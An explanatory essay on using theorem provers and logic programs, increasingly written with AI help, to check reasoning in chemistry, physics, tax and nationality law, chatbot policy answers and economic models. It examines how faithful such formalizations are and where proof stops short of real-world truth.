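Chemists were using Lean before AI could do much of the work. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) begins with Langmuir's model of adsorption, which describes how gas molecules stick to a surface. In equilibrium, molecules land on empty sites as fast as they leave occupied ones. If θ is the fraction of sites that are occupied, P is the pressure, and a and d are constants for landing and leaving, then

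a P (1 − θ) = d θ.

Solving for θ gives θ = KP/(1 + KP), where K = a/d. A chemist would take it for granted that d is not zero, but a Lean proof must state it as a premise. The paper also proves that no gas sticks to the surface at zero pressure, which is a useful check on the definition.

It then formalizes the BET equation, which extends Langmuir's model to molecules that pile up in layers. The derivation replaces the geometric series 1 + x + x² + … with 1/(1 − x). That step is valid only when x lies between −1 and 1, so the formal version must include a condition that ensures this. Other examples come from thermodynamics and the physics of motion. Nobody doubted these results, so the main benefit was making their premises explicit.

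Laboratories use the BET equation to estimate the surface area of porous materials. A 2026 project called LeanBET verified such calculations in Lean. Krippendorf and colleagues see this as a start towards checking the steps that connect a measurement to a theory.

### Two AI-assisted projects

In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) tested how much one physicist could formalize with AI. They used 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out each problem and its solution, translated them into Lean, and revised the code until it compiled. An AI then compared the code with the original, and the physicist decided whether the code needed more work. The project took one month and cost about $50.

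All 200 formal proofs compile, but an AI judge rated only 72 per cent of the formal statements as preserving the logic of the original. For six collections of formal mathematics, the same judge's figures ranged from 77.5 to 98 per cent. Meadows and colleagues sorted the changes in logic into four kinds, which can occur together.

| What changed | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| A physical object became a simpler one | A quantum state, which is a vector, became a single complex number | Over 75% of quantum mechanics proofs |
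| General algebra replaced a calculation | An integral for the energy of moving a charge from far away became x − 0 = x | About 25% of all proofs |
| The proof used another method | Lean compared the derivatives of two equal functions, instead of differentiating directly | About 33% |
| Unstated premises became explicit | The formal version ruled out division by zero | About 25% |

Only the last of these is clearly an improvement. The first is the most serious because it removes much of the quantum mechanics and leaves a fact about complex numbers. Meadows and colleagues attribute this largely to Mathlib, which lacked direct support for vector calculus and the notation of quantum mechanics.

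In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by building a library of quantum mechanics for their AI agents to use. They had to alter 24 files in their copy of Mathlib because its definitions were too narrow to describe systems with several parts. The agents then formalized most of Nielsen and Chuang's textbook *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*. The project covers 505 of the book's 687 theorems, exercises and other numbered items. The rest include essay questions, graphs, intuitive arguments and claims about infinite-dimensional systems.

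Most of the formalized items became a benchmark of 1,019 statements for other AI systems to prove. Yin and colleagues have a proof of every statement but keep the proofs private so that models can't train on them. Some of these proofs differ from the book's. For example, one exercise is to show that every quantum channel (a process that turns quantum states into other states) leaves at least one state unchanged. The book recommends Schauder's theorem, but Mathlib doesn't contain it, so the formal proof uses an averaging argument.

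The items share many definitions, which makes serious mistakes in those definitions less likely. The median item shares 84 per cent of the definitions and lemmas it depends on with at least one other item. Team members and a few outside readers also compared formal statements with the book, but they don't report how many were faithful, so it is hard to say how much better this approach works than that of Meadows and colleagues.

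### Why physics is harder to translate than mathematics

Physicists often define one concept in several ways. Electromagnetism, for example, can be described using fields or potentials, and each suits different calculations. Meiburg and colleagues define quantum states as matrices, which is convenient for quantum computing, while *Lean-Quantum* defines them without choosing the coordinates that a matrix requires. Meiburg and colleagues also found that published definitions of a "quantum resource theory", the setting for the generalized Stein's lemma, disagree with each other and are too imprecise to translate directly into Lean. Some specify which states are freely available, some specify which operations are, and some specify both.

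Even "stable" is ambiguous in the Higgs example. It can mean that V is bounded below, or that V rises to infinity as the fields become infinitely large. The counterexample fails both tests, but a potential that is zero everywhere passes only the first. Anyone formalizing a paper has to decide which meaning its author intended. A library can include alternative definitions, preferably with proofs of when they agree.

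Conventions cause similar trouble. In the usual notation for supersymmetric models, the two Higgs doublets have opposite hypercharges, −½ and +½. Maniatis and colleagues give both doublets +½, so using a formula from one convention in the other without converting it may give a wrong result. An expert would probably notice, but a formalizer who overlooked the difference could still prove many valid theorems.

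Physicists also use the same words for real things and for the mathematics that describes them. This makes it easy to turn a physical law into a definition by accident. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that an object starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance of ½at² in time t:

```lean
def distanceTraveled (a t : ℝ) : ℝ := a * t ^ 2 / 2

theorem distanceTraveled_eq (a t : ℝ) :
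    distanceTraveled a t = a * t ^ 2 / 2 := rfl
```

The theorem is true only because the definition already says so. (`rfl` is a proof that the two sides are the same by definition.) A faithful version has to describe the motion and derive the distance:

```lean
theorem distance_from_rest (a : ℝ) (x v : ℝ → ℝ)
    (velocity : ∀ t, HasDerivAt x (v t) t)
    (acceleration : ∀ t, HasDerivAt v a t)
    (start : x 0 = 0) (rest : v 0 = 0) :
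    ∀ t, x t = a * t ^ 2 / 2
```

Here x is the position and v the velocity. The premises are that v is the rate of change of x, a is the rate of change of v, and both x and v are zero at time zero. Proving the result now requires integrating twice, as the student would have to do.

Premises, like definitions, can leave the physics out of a proof. Yin and colleagues found an example in an earlier benchmark, where a task asked for a proof of what phase estimation, a quantum algorithm, does to a combination of two special states. The formal statement never constructed the algorithm and assumed that it works on each special state separately. The proof then needed only one step, to show that the algorithm also works on the combination.

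Larger results can have exaggerated names too. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a 2026 project, *Formalization of QFT*, in which physicists and AI coding assistants constructed a quantum field in Lean and proved that it satisfies a standard list of axioms. This was substantial work, but the blog post *Formalization of QFT?* points out that the theorem is about a free field, whose particles don't interact. The theories that describe real particle collisions are much harder to construct.

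### Approximations need an explicit bound

Physicists approximate all the time, often without saying how large the error could be. For example, the force that pulls a pendulum back depends on sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, and textbooks replace sin θ by θ "for small angles". In Lean, `sin θ = θ` would be false for every angle except zero. One could instead prove a bound on the error:

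```lean
theorem small_angle (θ : ℝ) :
    |Real.sin θ - θ| ≤ |θ| ^ 3 / 6
```

At 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the error is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of the angle.

This bounds the error in the force, but not the error in the predicted motion. A pendulum that swings out to 0.1 radians takes about 0.06 per cent longer per swing than the approximation predicts. After roughly 800 swings, the prediction is off by half a swing and puts the pendulum on the wrong side. A theorem about the pendulum's position would need a separate bound that grows with time.

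Often nobody knows how to prove a bound. The formalizer can then assume one, for example that the neglected terms never exceed some number δ, and prove how far off the result could be. Krippendorf and colleagues think that stating such conditions could make it possible to formalize even approximate models. Stating them would also give someone with a simulation or a measurement a specific number to check.

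The bound must also have its quantifiers in the right order. Another benchmark task that Yin and colleagues criticize is about simulating a physical system on a quantum computer by dividing its evolution into m short steps. The error should shrink at least as fast as 1/m, which means that there is a constant K such that the error is at most K/m for every m. The Lean statement said instead that for every m there is a K such that the error is at most K/m. This is trivially true, because K can be m times the error, so even an approximation that never improved would satisfy it. The same kind of slip made a theorem in the 2006 Higgs paper false.

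### What experiments can settle

Much of theoretical physics rests on arguments that physicists trust but cannot make rigorous. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) proposes a way to formalize such arguments and tries it on the Seiberg–Witten solution, a well-known result about a supersymmetric theory. In Yin and colleagues' summary, the approach states the physical assumptions as explicit premises, uses a dictionary to connect physical quantities to mathematical objects, and has Lean check the rest.

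They apply the idea to the standard theory of conventional superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. The theory assumes that electrons effectively attract each other, and it uses an approximation that simplifies how they behave together. Neither has a complete mathematical justification, but once a physicist accepts both, rigorous mathematics leads to an equation for the temperature at which superconductivity begins. Experimenters can measure that temperature, and if it differed from the prediction of a checked derivation, physicists would know to look for the fault in the premises, the dictionary or the measurement.

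Experiments also constrain the Higgs model in ways that no proof about the stability of V could. Physicists usually add a second doublet, rather than some other kind of field, partly because of a measured relationship between the masses of two particles, the W and Z bosons. Doublets preserve that relationship automatically, while most alternatives do so only if their parameters are finely tuned. The model also predicts electrically charged Higgs bosons, and by 2006 experiments at the LEP collider had ruled out any lighter than about 84 times the mass of a proton.

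Economists test their models too, but they rarely get such clear answers. An electron has the same mass in every laboratory, whereas bidders differ from one auction to the next and may change their behaviour when the rules change. Some of economists' assumptions are also hard to test, as Lipman's result showed for the common prior.

Some physical theories also can't be tested by experiment yet. The best-known example is string theory, most of whose distinctive effects would appear only at energies far beyond those of any existing collider. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest using formalization to prove that certain effects at lower energies must occur in every version of string theory that satisfies some broad assumptions. If experimenters then showed that such an effect was absent, they would have evidence against all of those versions.

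## Which parts of a policy or legal claim can a machine check?

An argument about the minimum wage can mix several kinds of claim. "This café owes its dishwasher $75" is about what a rule requires, "a higher minimum would eliminate jobs" is about what a policy will cause, and "we should raise it anyway" is about whether the policy is worth doing. A computer can check reasoning about any of these, but the premises come from different places. Most premises for the first claim are in the statute. The second requires evidence about how employers behave, and the third requires someone to decide how much a lost job matters compared with a pay rise for everyone who keeps theirs.

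### A nationality act as a set of rules

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into if–then rules that a computer could run. It took her two months, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, estimate that the complete act needs about 500 rules. They had about 150 running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Simplified, the first rule is:

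```
X is a British citizen if
    X was born in the UK on some date D,
    D is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and
    on D, a parent of X was a British citizen or settled in the UK
```

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions. Some conditions follow from other rules, such as the one that defines "settled". For the rest, the program prompts the user for facts like Peter's date of birth and his father's name. It can also list the rules it used to reach its answer. Given the rules and the facts, the conclusion follows as strictly as a theorem from its premises.

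Law differs from mathematics in one way that caused the team real trouble. A theorem stays proved whatever anyone discovers later, but a legal conclusion may hold only until someone shows otherwise. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents later turn up and neither of them qualifies, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. (The act has no provision for this case, which its drafters don't seem to have anticipated.)

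Prolog, the language the team used, treats anything it cannot prove as false. This works well for most exceptions, but here it can reverse the law. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either qualifies, so it treats both as not qualifying, counts this as "the contrary", and denies the infant citizenship. The team solved this by requiring that both parents be known, and known not to qualify, before the exception applies.

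Sergot and colleagues wrote the rules by trial and error, because later sections of the act kept changing the meaning of earlier ones. For example, a child can become legitimate when its parents marry, and the man counts as its father only from then on. They therefore had to change "Z is a parent of X" to "Z is a parent of X on date D" throughout. They compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A program can derive consequences from them rigorously, but there is no equally rigorous way to show that the rules match the act. The same problem of faithfulness arises when a language model writes Lean.

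### Tax law

Tax and benefits law suits computers better than most law because much of it already describes a calculation. It is still hard to program because later paragraphs can change earlier rules. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) shows this with section 121 of the US tax code. Someone who sells a home they have owned and lived in for at least two of the past five years can exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their taxable income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. Another cancels the exclusion if the seller already used it in the previous two years, and a third restores the $500,000 limit for some widows and widowers.

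A single person who makes a $300,000 profit selling a home would normally pay tax on $50,000 of it. If they had used the exclusion on another sale 18 months earlier, they would pay tax on all $300,000. Anyone who read only the first paragraph would get both cases wrong.

Catala is a programming language designed for legal rules with exceptions. Each rule applies unless a higher-priority exception does, so the code can follow the order of the statute, and a lawyer can compare the two paragraph by paragraph. The programmer also has to make small decisions that the statute leaves open. For example, the 2021 version of Catala represents durations as numbers of days, so the programmer must decide how many days make "two years".

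When Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to formalize French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official implementation. They also used a proof assistant to verify the main steps in translating Catala code into an ordinary program. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the law into Catala, for which they rely on lawyers and programmers working together. By March 2026 the project had completed trials with France's family-benefits fund and its tax administration, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

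AI can now do much of the translation. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate 26 US tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. They chose forms and instructions because statutes need much more interpretation. The model wrote one function for each box the taxpayer has to calculate. The system then ran the functions on completed returns, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong result. Han and colleagues tested the program on returns that accountants had written separately.

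GPT-6 got 66 per cent of the returns entirely right when it worked them out directly with access to web search, while the Lean program it wrote got 100 per cent. (The scores for direct answers are all multiples of 2 per cent and those for programs are multiples of 2.5, so the two methods were probably tested on slightly different sets of returns.) Other models did less well. Programs by Claude Opus 5.5 got 85 per cent of returns right with this method and 95 per cent with ordinary debugging.

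Lean serves here mainly as a programming language, and there is no theorem that the program follows tax law. The evidence is 51 test returns, which exercise only about 73 per cent of the program's branches, so a perfect score does not rule out errors in the rest.

Han and colleagues used proofs to compare 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with a reference version. They proved that 43 agreed with the reference for every possible input. Of the seven that differed, six contained mistakes by the model. In the seventh case, the reference was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the official instructions allow $200,000.

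### Checking a chatbot against a policy

If an airline's chatbot promises a refund that the airline's policy doesn't allow, the airline may face a legal claim. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks to catch such answers before customers see them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* explains how it works. A language model first translates the company's policy into logical rules, which a person can review. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the three translations agree, a program called an SMT solver compares them with the rules. The solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together.

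The answer is valid if its conclusion follows from the rules and premises, and invalid if the conclusion contradicts them. If the conclusion could be true or false depending on unstated facts, the service returns "satisfiable" with an example of each case.

In one example, a park charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the resulting price with credits, which are worth $1 each but cost 60 cents and are sold in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 per cent off. Visitors also pay 10 per cent tax on whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it answers no.

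Without credits, the chatbot is right. The low-season price is $37.50, the discount reduces it to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. With credits, the discount is smaller and the price before tax is $38.125. But 15 credits cost $9, and using them lowers what the visitor spends to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is low enough to get in. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025 had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

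Amazon advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for the service, most recently in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest figure in the research paper by An and colleagues is 99.4 per cent, but it measures what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. The table compares the service with two alternatives on 563 answers about policy documents, each tested three times. The last row is calculated from the same totals.

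| Checker | Wrong approvals, % of all decisions | Correct answers it approved, % | Approvals that were right, % | Decisions that were right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks | 0.6 | 14.9 | 94.4 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 2.9 | 55.0 | 92.7 | 67.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 7.0 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 83.8 |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 33.0 |

So Amazon's service rejects or defers about six in seven correct answers. About one in 18 of the answers it approves is wrong. That share is only slightly higher for the Claude judge, which approves almost four times as many correct answers. An and colleagues reply that their customers mostly want to know how likely any given exchange is to end in a wrong approval, and that a deferred answer can go to a human agent, or back to the chatbot with the solver's example. On policies from six real businesses, three rounds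 of such feedback raised the share of answers judged valid from 9 to 46 per cent. This defence is reasonable for a bank, but most buyers would not expect these results from a service with "99% accuracy".

Nobody had reviewed the formal policies in that test. In a separate case study, someone spent several hours correcting the formal version of Ryanair's refund policy. After the corrections, the service approved 45.5 per cent of correct answers, up from 25 per cent, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the study had only 62 test decisions, and the person making the corrections could see about two thirds of the tests.

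One error involved a general rule with exceptions, the pattern that Catala handles. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The AI had translated the rule and its exceptions as unconditional rules, so they contradicted each other. Another problem was in the policy itself, which offers a possible refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late. It doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can still claim, and only the airline can settle that.

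### Vague words and disputed facts

The British Nationality Act sometimes requires "good character". Sergot and colleagues left the term undefined, so their approach produces qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". In Lean terms, good character is a hypothesis of the theorem, and someone else has to establish it. They treated the minister's discretion the same way, with one rule for the standard case and another for when the minister decides to make an exception.

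The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that most general words in law have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. *Closing the Loop* (2026) repeats his example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car, a bicycle, or a tank on a war memorial. A formalizer could define a vehicle as anything built to carry people under its own power, which bans the tank, or as anything that can currently do so, which allows it. A machine can check whether the tank is banned under either definition, but the rule itself doesn't include either one.

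This vagueness is often deliberate. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as examples of terms that leave room for context and changing social norms. A programmer who replaces "within a reasonable time" with "within 14 days" has changed the law, even if 14 days is a sensible figure. A legislature can choose to make that change, and a company can do the same with its own policies, which may help. In tests for *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model reviewing contracts was right 76.1 per cent of the time with only the company's original policy, and 84.4 per cent when it also had a more explicit version of the rule.

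Formalizing a legal text with several AI models can show where the text is vague. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models formalize ten provisions of EU law. A solver then searched for cases in which two versions of a provision would lead to different outcomes, and an AI turned some of these cases into realistic stories for a lawyer to judge. Even versions with almost the same structure gave different outcomes in many cases. Some of these differences matched controversies among legal commentators, so they were not simply model errors.

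Agreement between translations is harder to interpret. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) formalized 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, translated the results back into English, formalized that English, and compared the two formal versions. As in mathematics, the two can match because both contain the same error. And if a rule has two defensible readings, a match may only mean that the model chose the same one both times.

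*Know Your Limits* (2026) suggests a promising next step. When a legal conclusion doesn't follow from the text alone, a solver could look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. For the memorial tank, the lawyer would only have to decide whether a vehicle must be able to move. Without such a tool, an AI may add the assumption itself, and the paper lists invented axioms among the common errors in legal autoformalization.

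Facts can also be disputed. Whether Peter was born in the UK has a definite answer, but his account may conflict with the government's records. A program can work out what follows from each version, but deciding which to believe takes evidence, and possibly a judge. For example, a café that paid its dishwasher for 30 hours at $15 an hour owes $75 if the correct timesheet shows 35 hours, and nothing if it shows 30. Amazon's service can likewise verify that a passenger who was refused boarding may claim a refund, but it takes the passenger's account of what happened as a premise.

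A program also needs a way to handle facts that nobody has established, and in law that choice affects who bears the burden of proof. Prolog treats unproved claims as false, which amounts to putting the burden on whoever makes the claim, whereas the clause about abandoned infants puts it on whoever disputes the claim.

### One wage floor, two theorems

Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment depends on how employers behave, not on the wording of any statute, so an economist who wants to prove an answer has to begin with a model of that behavior. Suppose that w people want to work at a wage of w, so hiring L workers requires a wage of L. Suppose also that the Lth worker is worth 12 − L, so each additional worker is worth less than the one before.

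If many employers compete, none of them can affect the wage. They hire until the last worker is worth exactly what they have to pay, so 12 − L = L. Employment and the wage are both 6. A minimum wage of 7 makes them stop earlier, when 12 − L = 7. Employment falls to 5, and two of the seven people who want to work at that wage can't find a job.

Now suppose there is only one employer. To hire more people it has to raise the wage for everyone, so L workers cost L × L in total. Going from four workers to five would raise the wage bill from 16 to 25, an increase of 9, but output would rise by only 7.5. The employer therefore stops at four workers and pays a wage of 4. (In general, the last worker adds 2L to the wage bill, and 12 − L = 2L gives L = 4.) With a minimum wage of 7, hiring fewer people no longer lowers the wage, so the employer hires until 12 − L = 7, and employment rises to 5.

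One can state all of this in Lean, treating the competing employers together as one business that takes the wage as given. The proofs, which take a few lines at most, are left out:

```lean
def profit (wage workers : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  12 * workers - workers ^ 2 / 2 - wage * workers

theorem competing (L : ℝ) : profit 6 L ≤ profit 6 6
theorem competing_floor (L : ℝ) : profit 7 L ≤ profit 7 5

theorem single (L : ℝ) : profit L L ≤ profit 4 4
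theorem single_floor (L : ℝ) : profit (max 7 L) L ≤ profit 7 5
```

The first theorem states that at a wage of 6, no level of employment is more profitable than employing 6 workers. In the third, the wage is L because it rises with the number of workers. The last uses `max 7 L` because the employer must pay the legal minimum of 7 or the wage needed to attract L workers, whichever is higher.

All four theorems are true, and they don't contradict each other. A minimum wage of 7 reduces employment from 6 to 5 in the first pair and raises it from 4 to 5 in the second. The two models have the same workers and output and differ only in whether the employer's hiring affects the wage. Someone who read only "a checked proof shows that minimum wages reduce employment" couldn't tell which assumption the proof used.

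The effect also depends on the size of the increase. With a single employer, any minimum wage between 4 and 8 raises employment, and 6 raises it most. A minimum of 9 reduces employment to 3 in both models.

### Which model fits?

Economists have been testing this since at least the 1990s. In *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania's stayed the same. Employment at the New Jersey restaurants rose relative to those in Pennsylvania, which the competing-employers model doesn't predict. David Neumark and William Wascher then used restaurants' payroll records and found a fall in employment instead. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with government payroll data, which showed little effect.

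One pair of states at one moment could be unusual, so Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer studied 138 minimum-wage increases by US states between 1979 and 2016 in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019). They counted the jobs paying less than each new minimum that disappeared and the jobs paying the minimum or slightly more that appeared. Over five years the two numbers were about equal, so employers had mostly raised pay without cutting jobs. There were some signs of job losses in industries that compete with producers elsewhere, such as manufacturing. The study covers minimum wages up to 59 per cent of the median wage, so it provides little evidence about higher ones.

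In *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labour Market Concentration* (2024), José Azar and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly, using low-wage retail jobs. A higher minimum wage reduced employment where many employers competed for workers. The effect became less negative as hiring became more concentrated among a few employers, and it was positive in the most concentrated markets. We would expect this pattern if each model is roughly right in different places.

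Not everyone agrees that the overall effect is small. David Neumark and Peter Shirley (2022) reviewed American studies and found that about 79 per cent of the estimates were negative. Researchers also disagree about California's $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains, which took effect in April 2024. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer (2025) estimated that it reduced fast-food employment by about 3 per cent, while Denis Sosinskiy and Michael Reich (2025) found no loss. Both results depend on an estimate of what employment in California would have been without the increase.

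Overall, the evidence counts against a simple competing-employers model for moderate increases. That doesn't show that the single-employer model is right. Few workers have only one possible employer, and employment might hold steady for other reasons, such as restaurants raising their prices. A checked proof can establish what each explanation predicts, but not which one is correct.

### What a future dollar is worth

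People who agree on what a policy would do can still disagree about whether to adopt it, especially if the costs come now and the benefits much later. Economists compare the two using a discount rate r, dividing a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)ᵗ. At 1.4 per cent a year, preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today. At 5.5 per cent, it is worth about $4,700. A flood barrier that costs $50,000 and prevents this damage is therefore worth building at the first rate but not at the second. Lean can verify both calculations, but that doesn't settle which rate to use.

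These rates come from a well-known argument about climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government implied about 1.4 per cent, and the economist William Nordhaus argued for about 5.5. Both used a formula associated with the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the rate at which people get richer. The number η measures how much less an extra dollar matters to someone who is already rich. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Finally, δ is a discount on people's welfare simply because it comes later. Changing Stern's values to Nordhaus's one at a time shows where the disagreement comes from:

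| Values used | δ | η | g | r | $1 million in 100 years is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| With Nordhaus's growth rate | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| With his η as well | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| With his δ as well | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Growth is an empirical matter, though nobody knows how rich people will be in 2126. Here it accounts for a factor of about two, but the exact share depends on the order in which one changes η and g, because η multiplies g. Most of the gap comes from η and δ, which are largely ethical. A δ of 1.5 per cent means that the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for less than a quarter of ours. Stern thought that the date of a person's birth was no reason to count them for less, and set δ at 0.1 per cent only to account for the chance that humanity won't survive.

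Nordhaus chose values that fit the returns people actually earn on investments, partly because money spent on reducing emissions could earn those returns elsewhere. He didn't claim that people in the future matter less. Economists can measure what investors earn, but whether investors' behaviour should determine what we owe to people who can't take part in today's markets is an ethical question. A proof assistant can check that the premises imply 5.5 per cent, so anyone who rejects that figure must also reject at least one premise, but it can't help them decide which one.

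### Antitrust

Antitrust cases combine disputes about rules with disputes about effects. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics, often uses Lean. He told Lichtenberg that the big disputes "aren't about proving results in a model". They are more often about how to define the market, meaning which companies compete with each other. Sometimes they are about language, he said, as in the appeal over Google's search business, where people were parsing the exact words of an earlier decision about Microsoft.

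A hypothetical merger shows how much depends on the market's definition. Regulators often measure concentration with an index, calculated by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Suppose three companies make premium ice cream, with shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the two smaller ones want to merge. The index would rise from 3,400 to 5,200. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800, so this one would be presumed harmful.

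But if premium ice cream is a tenth of all ice cream sales, and shoppers readily switch to ordinary brands, the relevant market is arguably all ice cream. Each of the merging companies then has 3 per cent of it, and the merger adds only 18 points. Both calculations are correct, so the companies and the regulator would argue about whether shoppers who find premium ice cream too expensive buy a cheaper brand.

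Kominers hopes EconLib will help here. He told Lichtenberg that experts in these cases often argue about the foundations of the economic models behind the measures in the merger guidelines, and he would like them to be clear about "what world model you're assuming" before they choose a measure. For the ice cream companies, a formal model could show that a predicted price rise depends on the premise that few shoppers would switch to ordinary brands. The two sides would still disagree about that premise, but they could test it against sales data.

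## Why can a proved theorem leave the real-world question open?

A regulator who relies on a checked theorem about the ice cream merger wants to conclude that prices will rise, but the theorem shows only that they will rise if its premises hold exactly. Economic premises are usually idealizations, simplifications that everyone involved knows to be false, such as that all shoppers are alike. Real shoppers satisfy such premises roughly at best, so the regulator needs some further reason to think that prices will still rise when the premises are slightly off.

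George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, which Robert Sugden examines in detail in *Credible Worlds* (2000), shows how much this can matter. Sellers know how good their own cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the owners' values are spread evenly from zero to $10,000. At a price of p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on sale is then worth at most p/2 to its owner, and at most 0.75p to a buyer. No buyer will pay p for that, so nobody trades at any price.

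If the worst car is worth $100 instead of nothing, the average car on sale at price p is worth (p + 100)/2 to its owner and 0.75p + 75 to a buyer, which is at least p for any price up to $300. The cheapest 2 per cent of cars can therefore sell. The conclusion that nobody trades is false for any positive minimum, however small, but the weaker conclusion that good cars stay off the market still holds here. That conclusion would also fail if cars were worth 2.5 times as much to buyers as to their owners, because every car could then sell.

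A theorist could prove a more general theorem covering a range of minimum values and multipliers. Axiom's formalization of Aumann's theorem includes a result of this kind, for people who are only nearly certain of each other's beliefs. But a general theorem has premises too, and someone still needs evidence that the real market lies within its range.

### The moon over Greenland

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s about proofs that programs are correct. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof that the American missile-warning system was correct would not have prevented its false alarm on 5 October 1960. That day, the early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat doubted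 the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

A proof that a program is correct compares the program with a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. In one of Smith's examples, the specification asks for two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 satisfies the specification, even though the specification's author wanted 2 and 7. If the author rules out 1, the program can still satisfy it by returning −1 and −14. The proof establishes only that two formal descriptions are compatible, so Smith would prefer to call it a proof of "relative consistency".

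Unlike the factoring example, which is a failure of faithfulness, the moon case was a failure of adequacy. The designers' model of what their radar might detect did not include the moon. A specification based on that model would have left it out too, so checking the program against the specification would not have revealed the problem. A simulation would have had the same omission. According to Smith, people trust programs mostly because those programs have worked for a long time in the setting they were built for, and nobody could give a missile defence system that kind of trial.

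The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that it was "not even a theoretical possibility" for proofs to guarantee how programs perform. He reasoned that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, which we can only learn about from experience and so never with certainty.

Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that he was attacking a straw man, because researchers in the field did not promise absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised them, and he compared the signatories to religious zealots.

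The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the matter in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He thought both sides were prone to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Hoare had written that one can deduce from a program's text everything it will do "in any given environment". Barwise pointed out that "environment" could mean the program's actual surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and deduction is enough only if it means the model.

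Barwise saw program verification as applied mathematics, like predicting the motion of the planets. Nobody can prove that a model fits the real world, but successful predictions can justify a lot of confidence in it. He considered models of computers better than most, but models of the people who use them much worse, and he thought people were far harder to model than the solar system.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against him, wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She added that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, meaning that the software did what its designers asked for.

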